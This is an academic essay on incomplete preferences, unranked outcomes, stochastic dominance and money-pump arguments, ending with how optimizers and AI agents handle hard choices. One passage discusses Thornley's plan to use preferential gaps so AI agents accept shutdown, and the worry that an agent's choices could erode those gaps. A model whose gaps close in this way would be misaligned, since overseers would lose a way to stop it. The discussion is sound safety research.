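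In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) defend the reasoning from chances. They first question the idea that you may adopt now whatever attitude you know you'd have with full information. Suppose a coin has been tossed and you can win a dollar by betting on heads or on tails. You know that you wouldn't be indifferent between the bets if you were fully informed, but you should be indifferent now. An opponent has to explain why a lack of preference under full information carries over to your present attitude when a lack of indifference does not.

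They also examine what it means to care about outcomes. Someone chooses between two gambles, set up like the two boxes, that each give an even chance of a legal career or a career as a poet. One gamble adds a dollar of salary to both outcomes. The legal career pays better and poetry is more fulfilling. The gambles have equal expected fulfilment, but the one with the extra dollar has a higher expected salary. So the features of the careers that this person cares about favour that gamble, even though neither career is better overall.

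Their direct argument compares an apple, an orange and poison. Nobody thinks it matters whether you get an apple on heads and poison on tails or the reverse, and the same goes for an orange and poison. They then list what you get in each of three equally likely states.

1. Start with apple, orange, poison.
2. Swap the apple and the poison, which gives poison, orange, apple.
3. Swap the poison and the orange, which gives orange, poison, apple.
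4. Swap the poison and the apple, which gives orange, apple, poison.

Each swap exchanges poison with a fruit and leaves a gamble that is equally good, so by transitivity the first and last gambles are equally good. Both give poison in the third state, so we can ignore that state. The only remaining difference is that an apple has been swapped for an orange, so that swap makes no difference either. The same argument works with holidays in place of fruit, so it makes no difference which side of the coin goes with which holiday, and the larger box is better.

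The argument depends on transitivity and on the principle that we can ignore states in which two gambles have the same outcome. Some theories of risk reject this principle, but Hare's puzzle hardly seems a good reason to do so.

In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, Lederman (2023) finds a further problem for the opposing view. Mira loves both marbles and matchsticks, cannot always say how many of one would make up for losing some of the other, and neither likes nor dislikes risk. One gamble takes four matchsticks from her on heads and gives her four on tails, so on average she gains nothing. Another takes two marbles on heads and gives her four on tails, so on average she gains one marble. The second gamble is plainly better. But whether the coin lands heads or tails, she may be unable to rank what the two gambles would give her, so reasoning from each result separately permits her to take the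 first.

The case for the larger box is therefore strong, and someone who thinks some outcomes can't be ranked can accept it. Suppose the planner has two policies. The first leads to the Varied future if some unknown fact about technology holds and to the Blissful future if it doesn't. The second does the reverse, and also brings a better orchestra either way. If the fact is as likely to hold as not, she should choose the second policy, even though she cannot rank the two futures.

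### The theorem

Tarsney and colleagues use risk to argue that no outcomes are unranked. Patricia and Peter, from the earlier example, could each be an artist (life a) or a banker (life b). Suppose these lives are unranked, and life a+ is a slightly better artist's life. A fair coin decides each of two lotteries.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | Patricia has a, Peter has b | Patricia has b, Peter has a |
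| Lottery 2 | Patricia has a+, Peter has a | Patricia has b, Peter has b |

Two principles conflict here. Under *Personal Good*, one lottery is better than another if it gives some people better prospects and everyone else equally good ones, with each person's prospects compared by stochastic dominance. Under *Negative Dominance*, one lottery is better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. In the argument's notation, Patricia's life comes first in each outcome.

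1. In Lottery 1 Patricia has an even chance of a and of b. In Lottery 2 she has an even chance of a+ and of b, which is better.
2. Peter has an even chance of a and of b in both lotteries.
3. By Personal Good, Lottery 2 is better.
4. The outcomes of Lottery 2 are (a+, a) and (b, b), and those of Lottery 1 are (a, b) and (b, a). Neither of the first two is better than either of the others.
5. By Negative Dominance, Lottery 2 is not better.

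So if a and b are unranked, at least one of the two principles is false. The same proof applies when b is non-existence, so it is also a problem for any neutral range for added lives.

Hare's puzzle doesn't raise this problem. One possible prize in the larger box, skiing with a dollar, is better than one possible prize in the regular box, skiing without a dollar. These prizes come up on different sides of the coin, but that doesn't matter for Negative Dominance, so someone who takes the larger box can still accept it. Schoenfield and those who agree with her need a stronger principle, which compares outcomes one state at a time. That principle implies Negative Dominance, so they can't reject Negative Dominance and keep their view.

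Step 4 needs further assumptions. One is Transmission, the principle that swapping one life for an unranked one leaves the outcomes unranked. It implies that (a, a) and (b, b) are unranked with (a, b) and (b, a). To get from (a, a) to (a+, a), Tarsney and colleagues assume that some slight change to a life in (a, a) leaves the outcome unranked with both outcomes of Lottery 1. If the change has to be for the worse, a similar proof shows that Lottery 2 is worse although none of its outcomes is worse. They also assume that lotteries of this kind exist and can be compared.

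Finding exceptions to these assumptions isn't enough to defeat the proof, because it needs only one pair of lives for which step 4 is true. Anyone who takes small improvements as evidence that lives are unranked will find it hard to deny that such a pair exists. A critic also can't object that (a+, a) is better than (a, b) on the grounds that Patricia gains and Peter doesn't lose, since that rule leads to a circular ranking.

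### From two people to two galaxies

Two groups of any size can take the place of the two people. Suppose that each of two galaxies could become either Varied or Blissful, and that these two outcomes for a galaxy are unranked whatever the rest of the future is like. In Lottery 1, the coin decides which galaxy becomes Varied, and the other becomes Blissful. In Lottery 2, the coin decides whether both become Varied or both become Blissful, and if both become Varied, somebody in the first galaxy has a slightly better life.

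That one person has better chances in Lottery 2, and everyone else who might live in either galaxy has the same chances in both lotteries, so Lottery 2 is better by Personal Good. But a future with two Varied galaxies, or two Blissful ones, is not better than a future with one of each, so Lottery 2 is not better by Negative Dominance. Unranked ways of filling a galaxy therefore lead to the same contradiction as unranked careers, even if all the individual lives can be ranked. Tarsney and colleagues point out that the groups may be infinite, so the argument also covers the endless futures in which generations alternate between welfare 1 and 0.

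They then show that someone who accepts a complete ranking of outcomes has good reason to accept a complete ranking of prospects. Suppose a prospect based on a coin toss gives a world of ten people on heads and a world of twenty different people on tails. We can move all thirty into the heads world and leave the tails world empty. Everyone keeps the same chance of the same life, so by Personal Good the new prospect is exactly as good as the old one. If we do this to two prospects, both have an empty world on tails, and the better prospect is the one with the better world on heads.

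The proof covers prospects with finitely many possible outcomes. It uses transitivity and stochastic dominance, and assumes that for any outcome there is an equally good one with entirely different people in it. The conclusion is strong. Many people who rank all outcomes still think that some prospects are unranked because reasonable attitudes to risk differ.

### Denying one of the principles

Tarsney and colleagues mainly consider giving up Negative Dominance. This is easiest for those who, like Broome and Dorr and colleagues, think that apparent gaps in a ranking are cases where it is indeterminate which complete ranking is correct. If a is at least as good as b on a given complete ranking, then a+ is better than b, and (a+, a) is better than both outcomes of Lottery 1. If b is better than a, then (b, b) is better than both. So on every complete ranking, Lottery 2 has an outcome that is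 better than either outcome of Lottery 1, though it may be indeterminate which outcome that is.

This suggests a weaker principle, on which one lottery is better than another only if, on every admissible complete ranking, some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. Tarsney and colleagues conjecture that this principle is consistent with Personal Good for finite lotteries. Negative Dominance may seem obvious only because it is easy to confuse with the weaker principle.

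Rabinowicz, who counts a thing as better if everyone ought to prefer it, could say something similar about parity. If some people may prefer a and others may prefer b, each person still has reason to prefer Lottery 2, because each prefers one of its outcomes to both outcomes of Lottery 1. The theorem is a bigger problem for Raz, because if no positive relation holds between the two lives, it is less clear why complete rankings of them should matter.

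Another reason to deny Negative Dominance has nothing to do with complete rankings. Someone might think that how things go for each person is what fundamentally matters, and that an outcome's overall value is a useful but incomplete summary. A principle that compares lotteries only by the overall value of their outcomes could then fail to account for Lottery 2 being better for Patricia and no worse for Peter.

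Others deny Personal Good. Suppose one lottery gives two people welfare 1 each on heads and 0 each on tails. In another, the coin decides which of them gets slightly more than 1 and which gets 0. Personal Good favours the second lottery because it gives each person slightly better prospects, but an egalitarian may prefer the first, in which they are always equal. Denying Personal Good for this reason doesn't help much against the theorem. If we make a life in the theorem's Lottery 1 slightly worse, instead of improving one in its Lottery 2, each outcome of Lottery 2 is perfectly equal and Personal Good still favours it.

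A taste for variety better explains a preference for Lottery 1. Someone who thinks a future is richer if it contains both Varied and Blissful galaxies will prefer this lottery because it is certain to produce one of each. She has to reject Personal Good, since nobody's own prospects explain her preference. Tarsney and colleagues leave open whether a view on which outcomes are unranked because of such overall features could justify rejecting Personal Good. But she prefers Lottery 1 because she ranks outcomes with both kinds of galaxy higher, which does not by itself show that any outcomes are unranked.

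Personal Good is also open to doubt because it treats a lottery as good or bad for a person. People benefit from how their lives go, and it isn't obvious that they also benefit from how their lives might have gone.

### A conflict without unranked outcomes

The two principles also conflict when there are infinitely many possible outcomes and no limit on population, even if every pair of outcomes can be ranked. Tarsney and colleagues give an example in which each state in a series has two-thirds the probability of the one before. The table shows the first four states of one lottery, with a dash for people who don't exist.

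| | State 1 (1/3) | State 2 (2/9) | State 3 (4/27) | State 4 (8/81) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Persons 2 to 3 | – | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Persons 4 to 7 | – | – | −1 | 1 |
| Persons 8 to 15 | – | – | – | −1 |
| Total welfare | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

In one lottery, each possible person has, if they exist, a two-thirds chance of welfare 1 and a one-third chance of −1. The total is −1 in every state, because the newest group, whose members have −1, always outnumbers by one all the earlier groups combined, whose members have 1. Reversing every sign gives a second lottery, in which everyone's chances are worse but the total is certain to be 1. Personal Good implies that the first lottery is better. But if outcomes with more total welfare are better, every outcome of the first lottery is worse than every outcome of the second, so Negative Dominance implies that the first is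 not better.

At least one of the principles therefore has exceptions that don't depend on unranked outcomes, which should make us less sure of it in finite cases too. But the example doesn't show which principle to give up, and it requires an infinite series of ever larger populations. A defender of complete rankings can still say that both principles hold wherever populations are limited.

### Several goods at once

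Lederman derives a similar conflict without comparing different people. He starts with Mira's marbles and matchsticks, then applies the argument to what makes a life good, such as achievement and happiness. The pair (4, −2) stands for a change in which Mira's life gains 4 units of achievement and loses 2 of happiness. Suppose that neither (4, −2) nor (−2, 4) would make her life better or worse, or leave it equally good.

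He replaces Personal Good with two other principles. Under *Unidimensional Expectations*, a gamble whose outcomes differ in only one good is exactly as good as its average. Under *Independence*, if one gamble is at least as good as another, it is still at least as good after we mix each with a third gamble in the same proportion.

1. An even chance of (4, 0) and (−4, 0) is exactly as good as no change, and so is an even chance of (0, 4) and (0, −4). This is Unidimensional Expectations.
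2. By Independence, an equal chance of all four is also exactly as good as no change.
3. Replace (−4, 0) with (−4, 4), and (0, −4) with (4, −4). Each replacement is an improvement, so the new gamble is better than no change.
4. In the new gamble, (−4, 4) and (0, 4) differ only in achievement and average (−2, 4). The other two, (4, 0) and (4, −4), differ only in happiness and average (4, −2).
5. By both principles, an even chance of (−2, 4) and (4, −2) is exactly as good as the new gamble, and therefore better than no change.

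But neither (−2, 4) nor (4, −2) is better than no change, so Negative Dominance implies that the gamble isn't better either. Lederman proves that the conflict remains if large enough gains in one good can make up for losses in another and people either value extra units less and less or dislike risk.

A planner with a range of exchange rates faces the same conflict. In the earlier example, the Varied future has 10 units of friendship, the Blissful future has 20 units of pleasure, and a unit of friendship is worth between 1 and 4 units of pleasure. Suppose she can also choose a guaranteed mixed future with 5 units of friendship and 9 of pleasure.

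| | Worth at rate 1 | Worth at rate 2 | Worth at rate 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Blissful | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Coin toss between them, on average | 15 | 20 | 30 |
| Mixed | 14 | 19 | 29 |

The mixed future is unranked with each of the other two. But the coin toss is worth one unit more than the mixed future at every rate, so if she takes the average at each rate, she has to prefer the toss.

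Lederman finds this kind of preference bizarre. The person has no preference among the three options, but she prefers a coin toss between two of them to the third, even though she doesn't value coin tosses for their own sake. He suspects that averaging leaves something out, because the toss will never give her the average, only a great deal of one good and none of the other.

Francis and Gustafsson make the opposite judgement about a similar case. A new employee can have a salary of $160,000 with 35 days of holiday, or toss a coin between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The toss averages $150,000 and 30 days, less of both than the fixed package. Preferring the fixed package seems natural, even for someone who can't rank it against either possible result of the toss. That preference also violates Negative Dominance. They conclude that the principle gives too much weight to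 whether one outcome is better overall, and too little to the money and holidays that make it better.

The two cases have the same structure, with the roles of the sure thing and the toss reversed. If the mixed future had 11 units of pleasure instead of 9, it would be better than the toss at every rate, just as the fixed package is better than its alternative. So someone who finds the employee's preference reasonable has some reason to trust averages in the planner's case too, even if the result seems odd there.

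The other way to resolve the conflict is to give up Independence. Lederman constructs a theory that does so while keeping Negative Dominance, stochastic dominance and Unidimensional Expectations, and proves it consistent. The theory averages a gamble only when all its outcomes can be ranked against each other. But he cannot explain why mixing in a third gamble should ever change which of two gambles is better, and he remains undecided between this theory and averaging at every rate. As with the theorem about Patricia and Peter, he thinks indeterminacy offers the most promising explanation of why Negative Dominance might fail.

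Lederman doubts that his puzzle is strong evidence for a complete ranking of outcomes. He argues that friendship and happiness make a life good, while the *expected* friendship and happiness in a gamble are good only in some other sense. It may be unclear which of two casino bets is worth more, but that gives us no reason to doubt that we can rank bundles of dollar bills exactly by value. Similarly, difficulty comparing gambles might be little evidence of how lives or futures compare.

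This is a reasonable reply, and Tarsney and colleagues acknowledge a similar one. But if outcomes have a complete ranking, we can keep Personal Good, Negative Dominance and Independence together in finite cases. Someone who believes in unranked outcomes still has to give up at least one principle that looked obvious.

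## What an optimizer can do with an incomplete ranking

If some futures are unranked relative to each other, whether because they are incomparable, on a par or borderline cases of "better", an optimizer may have no best option. But if its list of options is finite, at least one will be undominated, meaning that no other option on the list is better. The optimizer can find one by starting anywhere on the list and moving to a better option whenever there is one. Because the ranking is transitive, it never returns to an option it has left, so the search must end. Consistent with this, *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) concludes that small-improvement arguments need not reveal any problem for the possibility of rational choice. How much this helps an optimizer depends on how many options are undominated.

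### Dividing resources between two goods

In the exchange-rate model, a unit of friendship is worth between 1 and 4 units of pleasure, and one future is better than another if it is worth more at every rate in that range. Suppose a civilisation devotes a share *s* of its resources to friendship and the rest to pleasure, with diminishing returns to both, so that it gets 10√*s* units of friendship and 20√(1 − *s*) units of pleasure. If it devotes everything to friendship, it gets the Varied future, with 10 units of friendship. If it devotes everything to pleasure, it gets the Blissful future, with 20 units of pleasure.

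| Share for friendship | Friendship | Pleasure | Worth at rate 1 | Worth at rate 2 | Worth at rate 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (Blissful) | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 10% | 3.2 | 19.0 | 22.1 | 25.3 | 31.6 |
| 20% | 4.5 | 17.9 | 22.4 | 26.8 | 35.8 |
| 50% | 7.1 | 14.1 | 21.2 | 28.3 | 42.4 |
| 80% | 8.9 | 8.9 | 17.9 | 26.8 | 44.7 |
| 90% | 9.5 | 6.3 | 15.8 | 25.3 | 44.3 |
| 100% (Varied) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 40 |

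When friendship has 20 per cent of the resources, moving slightly more to it gains about one unit of friendship for each unit of pleasure lost. Below 20 per cent it gains more than that, so the move is an improvement at every admissible rate. At 80 per cent, gaining one more unit of friendship means losing 4 units of pleasure. Above 80 per cent the loss is more than 4 units, which no admissible rate justifies.

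The best share for friendship at rate *r* is *r*²/(*r*² + 4), which rises from 20 per cent at rate 1 to 80 per cent at rate 4. Every split in this range is best at some admissible rate, so no other split beats it at every admissible rate. The undominated splits are therefore exactly those that give friendship between 20 and 80 per cent.

The civilisation can discard the dominated splits, including the Varied and Blissful futures themselves. If returns did not diminish, it could discard nothing, because any two splits would be unranked. Even with diminishing returns, it has no single target, because no split is best at every admissible rate. But the stakes of the remaining choice are limited, because at any admissible rate every undominated split has at least 80 per cent of the value of the best one.

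Going through a list and keeping the better of each pair finds a best option when the ranking is complete, but it can fail when the ranking is incomplete. An optimizer that keeps either option when two are unranked might replace the 20 per cent split with the even split, and then replace the even split with the 10 per cent split, which is ahead of the even split at rate 1 and behind it at rate 4. But the 10 per cent split is worse than the 20 per cent split. To avoid this, the optimizer has to keep every option that nothing has beaten so far and compare each new option with all of them.

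### Trading down

An agent can make the same mistake by accepting a series of trades. Suppose a student holds the better-paid legal career, A+. She swaps it for the musical career, B, because B is not worse than A+. She then swaps B for the legal career without the extra salary, A, because A is not worse than B. She ends up with A when she could have kept A+. Thornley discusses a money pump of this kind in *There are no coherence theorems* and traces it to Chang's 1997 work. Writers on money pumps call the student's attitude to the two careers a *preferential gap*, meaning that she neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them.

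The student could refuse either swap without acting against her preferences, so nothing forces her to lose. Gustafsson (2022) nevertheless argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* that the case shows something irrational.

1. Making both swaps is irrational, because she knowingly ends up with something worse than what she could have kept for free.
2. If a series of choices is irrational, and the person's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
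3. Swapping B for A is not irrational. She doesn't prefer B to A, and A+ is no longer available, so having given it up is a sunk cost.
4. So if she makes both swaps, swapping A+ for B is irrational.
5. Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what she will in fact do later. So swapping A+ for B is irrational even if she then keeps B.

Gustafsson concludes that a rational person with a gap in their ranking will be cautious and refuse the first swap. He then designs a longer money pump that exploits this caution. Suppose a student has a legal job at $100,000 and doesn't rank any of the legal jobs described below against any of the musical jobs. She faces four decisions in turn.

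1. She can settle for a legal job at $99,000 or go on.
2. She can settle for a legal job at $98,000 or go on.
3. She can settle for a musical job at $50,000 or go on.
4. She must choose between her original legal job at $100,000 and a musical job at $49,000.

She can plan by working backwards. At decision 4 she might choose either job. At decision 3, going on might therefore leave her with music at $49,000 and can't lead to anything better than music at $50,000, so, being cautious, she settles for music at $50,000. At decision 2, she is then choosing between law at $98,000 and music at $50,000, and she might choose either. At decision 1, going on might leave her with law at $98,000 and can't lead to anything better than law at $99,000, so she settles for law at $99,000. She ends up with $1,000 less than if she had turned down every offer. Gustafsson takes this as an argument that rational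 preferences are complete.

### Refusing anything worse than what you turned down

Thornley replies that the student can follow a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. After swapping A+ for B, she refuses to swap B for A. In the longer pump, she will not take music at $49,000 after turning down music at $50,000. So if she reaches decision 4, she will take her original job, and she no longer needs the caution that led to the loss.

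The policy never requires her to act against a preference, as long as her preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming and she can predict her own later choices. If everything she could get by continuing were worse than something available now, she would foresee this and stop.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves a more general result. Under Petersen's rule, an agent first works out which plans are acceptable at the time of choosing, then uses what it passed up earlier only to break ties among them. An agent that follows this rule never foreseeably ends up with something worse than it could have had, even if some events are uncertain. The proofs don't require full transitivity, only that the agent's preferences never form a cycle that includes a strict preference.

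Gustafsson objects to such policies because he thinks the past shouldn't matter. Once A+ is gone, a student choosing between A and B has the same options whether or not she ever had A+, and he thinks only her preferences between those options should guide her. He also considers someone who is certain that she will stick to a tie-breaking rule. He replies that his argument assumes nothing about what she expects, so her certainty matters only if breaking the rule would be irrational, and it wouldn't be if only the available options matter.

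This reply is less damaging than it looks. Gustafsson agrees that it is rational for the student to keep B once she has it, so he would not criticise a student who follows the policy for her choice at that stage. He can only object to her earlier choice to give up A+ for B, and if she knows she will keep B, it is hard to see what she should be cautious about.

### What the policy costs

The policy requires memory, because the options an agent may choose depend on what it has already turned down. Two agents with the same preferences and the same options may therefore have to choose differently. Following the policy is easy for a student with two job offers but harder for a civilisation. Suppose one generation gives up the Varied future with the better orchestra to pursue the Blissful future. The policy then forbids its descendants to switch to the Varied future without the better orchestra,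 though it would have allowed the switch if the better orchestra had never been possible. The descendants may wonder why an option they no longer have should restrict them.

The policy also requires foresight. If the civilisation unexpectedly fails to reach the Blissful future, every future still available might be worse than one it turned down, and the policy would then rule out all of them.

A subtler problem is that the policy may gradually make an incomplete ranking work like a complete one. After swapping A+ for B, the student behaves as if she preferred B to A. This matters to Thornley because he hopes to use preferential gaps to design AI agents that willingly shut down when someone presses a button, and the design would fail if the agents' own choices filled the gaps. Petersen calls this the trammelling concern and answers it with the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that can't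 compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, but this doesn't show that it preferred the hay all along.

Petersen also proves a limit for agents that don't know what choices lie ahead. The rule fills no gaps unless new options appear, and then the number of mutually incomparable options caps how much it can fill. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that for agents who can plan ahead, the rule "just frontloads all the trammelling", because the agent settles everything when it chooses its first plan.

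### Gains from filling the gaps

John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that agents with gaps in their preferences have a reason to close those gaps. In their example, the two of them have to share a pizza. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy, while David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. They swap one pizza for another only if both prefer the new one. As a pair, they therefore have no preference between anchovy and mushroom. Both men prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but replacing mushroom with pepperoni still doesn't give the pair a preference between that pizza and anchovy, which is the pattern in the small-improvement argument.

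Suppose David scores mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy pizza 1, 2 and 3, and John scores them 2, 3 and 1. On 50 evenings they have a mushroom pizza and someone offers to swap it for anchovy. On another 50 they have anchovy and someone offers to swap it for pepperoni. John vetoes the first swap every time and David vetoes the second, so they eat 50 mushroom pizzas and 50 anchovy ones, for a total score of 200 for David and 150 for John.

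David and John could instead sign a contract in which each gives up the veto that blocks the other. They would then eat 50 anchovy pizzas and 50 pepperoni ones, which is worth 250 to David and 200 to John. If pepperoni were offered twice as often as anchovy, David could give way only half the time, at random, so that the number of anchovy pizzas stayed the same. Either way, the contract replaces mushroom with pepperoni and makes both men better off. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with gaps like this has an incentive to commit to more complete preferences.

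Thornley objects that the gain comes from the veto, which judges each trade on its own. An agent could instead compare whole sequences of trades and reject any sequence that is worse than another available one. It would then make the same gains without completing its ranking. Wentworth answers that real agents seldom know which trades they will be able to make. Thornley replies that an agent with a rough idea of the probabilities can treat each uncertain sequence as a lottery. An agent with no idea of them will never notice what it missed, so the loss gives it no reason to change its own preferences, though a far-sighted designer might want to change them.

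Another commenter points out that the argument depends on trades that people can repeat and reverse. If only one of two people can survive, neither will give up his life for better terms next time. A civilisation's choice of future may be just as irreversible.

Still, Wentworth and Lorell's conclusion has some force because a future is made of many parts. Suppose a planner is dividing resources on two planets, each with the returns in the table, and cares about the totals. She gives friendship 20 per cent on one planet and 80 per cent on the other. Each split is undominated on its own planet, and together they produce 13.4 units of friendship and 26.8 of pleasure. An even split on both planets would produce 14.1 and 28.3. By choosing separately, she loses about 5 per cent of each good.

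Any undominated plan for the two planets uses the same split on both, which is the best split at a single exchange rate. So a planner who avoids waste will act as if she had a complete ranking in that plan. This supports the commenter who said that the gaps in the ranking close when the agent adopts its first plan. But it doesn't show that she had a complete ranking before she chose, since she could just as reasonably have adopted a plan based on a different rate. Someone who wants a good future loses nothing when the gaps close, but it may matter to Thornley, who needs them to last.

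### Choosing among the undominated futures

Once a planner has discarded all dominated options, she could simply pick any of the rest. In the split example, every undominated split loses at most a fifth of the value available at each admissible rate, and the even split loses at most about 5 per cent. That makes the even split attractive, but it is best only at rate 2, so choosing it for this reason amounts to adopting that rate as a safe compromise.

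Tossing a coin is worse than compromising. A coin toss between the 20 and 80 per cent splits gives an average of 6.7 units of friendship and 13.4 of pleasure, less of both than the even split gives for certain. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), the philosopher Kangyu Wang allows that choosing at random is quick and easy and may be fair. It seems fine for choosing between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, but not for Sartre's student, who must either join the fight or stay with his mother. The future of a civilisation is more like the student's choice, since so much depends on it, and it would be unwise to leave it to a coin when a compromise is available.

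A planner could instead commit herself to one future, which on Chang's view would give her a new reason to bring it about. Commitment also prevents the waste on the two planets if everyone who works on the future sticks to one exchange rate, even an arbitrary one. This benefit comes from consistency, so it disappears if each generation commits to something different.

A group might also decide together. Wang describes how Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues compared policies for sharing donated livers in the United States. Sending livers further makes access depend less on where patients live, but longer transport damages the organs. They used patient records to simulate hundreds of policies and recorded the deaths, regional differences in access and distance travelled under each. They ruled out policies that others beat on every measure and left policymakers to choose among the rest.

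Voting could settle a choice like the one between splits. If each voter has an exchange rate and prefers splits closer to the one that is best at that rate, the median voter's favourite split will beat any other in a majority vote. With three or more goods, there may be no such winner, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Winning a vote also doesn't make a future better than the others. Voting gives people a say in a result they will live with, but most of the people affected by a choice of future don't exist yet and can't vote.

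Planners who can't decide often prefer to wait, and a theorem supports this. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence can't lower a rational agent's expected utility, and *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) summarises his theorem. The result can fail if other people react to what the agent learns, or if the agent's probabilities are imprecise.

In the split example, suppose that the right exchange rate is equally likely to be 1 or 4. A planner who has to divide the resources now can expect 32.0 units of value, measured in pleasure, compared with 33.5 if she can find out the rate first. Waiting is therefore worth about 5 per cent of the value of the future, and a delay that loses more than that is a mistake.

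The calculation assumes that there is a rate to discover. Isaac Levi's model similarly treats inquiry into values as identifying the relative weights of fixed values. Epistemicists think a correct rate exists but nobody can find it, while Raz and Chang think there isn't one. On either view, waiting could help only in other ways, for example if someone discovers how to combine deep pleasure with friendship without losing much of either.

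Being undecided may also be unpleasant in itself. *On the aversion to incomplete preferences* notes that some models treat incompleteness as temporary, so that people who keep their options open reveal a taste for flexibility. It proposes a model in which people dislike remaining undecided. That dislike might explain why planners rush, but it gives them little reason to, because their discomfort matters very little compared with the futures they are choosing between.

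### Artificial agents with several objectives

Wang is mainly concerned with artificial agents, which often have to balance several objectives. The software that plans a self-driving car's route, for example, weighs safety against comfort, progress and energy use. Engineers usually combine such objectives in one of two ways. They give each objective a weight and add up the weighted scores to get a single number for each option, or they use Pareto optimisation, which drops an option only if another is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one.

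Wang argues that neither a weighted sum nor Pareto optimisation can identify unranked options, which Wang calls incommensurable. A weighted sum ranks every pair of options. Pareto optimisation keeps far too many options, since it can't rule out having a piece of cake as an alternative to preventing the Holocaust. It also can't distinguish unranked options from equally good ones. In the split example, a weighted sum at rate 2 would recommend an even split and give no sign that other splits were reasonable. Pareto optimisation would keep every split from 0 to 100 per cent, because switching from one split to another always gains some of one good and loses some of the other.

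Wang argues that three problems follow. If no precise weights are correct, it is wrong to align an agent with any particular set. People may also be reluctant to trust an agent that never finds a choice hard, just as they would distrust someone who faced the dilemma of Sartre's student and felt no difficulty. And developers often train AI systems on people's choices, which don't show whether someone who went to Lisbon preferred it, picked it at random or came to prefer it after thinking further.

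Wang suggests an agent that contains several reward models with slightly different weights. The agent prefers an option if every model scores it highest, and treats the choice as hard if the models score different options highest. Wang doesn't test whether this works in practice. But it is the exchange-rate model in another form, and in the split example the agent need only check rates 1 and 4 to know whether two splits are ranked. Deciding which weights to admit is harder. Wang's claim that current AI agents can't identify hard choices therefore mostly concerns how engineers build them, and doesn't show that an optimizer must have this limitation.

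Wang doubts that the argument applies directly to language models, arguing that they only play the part of a decision-maker. That view is hard to defend when a model books the holiday itself, although Wang adds that no study has shown language models identifying options as incommensurable.

An agent that recognised a hard choice would still have to make it. Wang thinks people can resolve such choices by reconsidering what they want, but that no known technology lets an AI agent do something similar. Giving agents that ability might make them accountable for their choices, but it might also lead them to adopt goals that conflict with ours. Without it, an agent has to pick arbitrarily or ask a person, and a self-driving car in traffic doesn't have time to ask. There is more time to ask about decisions that shape the long-run future, and Wang allows that people may want to reserve some choices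 between values for themselves.

In a post about his 2025 article *Apples and oranges*, Allan McCay asks how anyone could align an agent with human values if it has no common measure for the outcomes it faces. He suggests that a system that excels at other tasks but can't rationally resolve such conflicts might be only "superishintelligent". If the options really are unranked, though, failing to rank them is not a defect in the agent. A capable agent could still discard the dominated options and apply the same weights throughout.

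In a later post, *An incommensurability benchmark*, McCay proposes a test of how well AI systems respond to incommensurable values. Such a test could use small improvements to distinguish a gap in the ranking from indifference. It would not show whether the system had recognised that neither option was better or was just unsure which was better. Wang points out that choices alone can't reveal this about people either.
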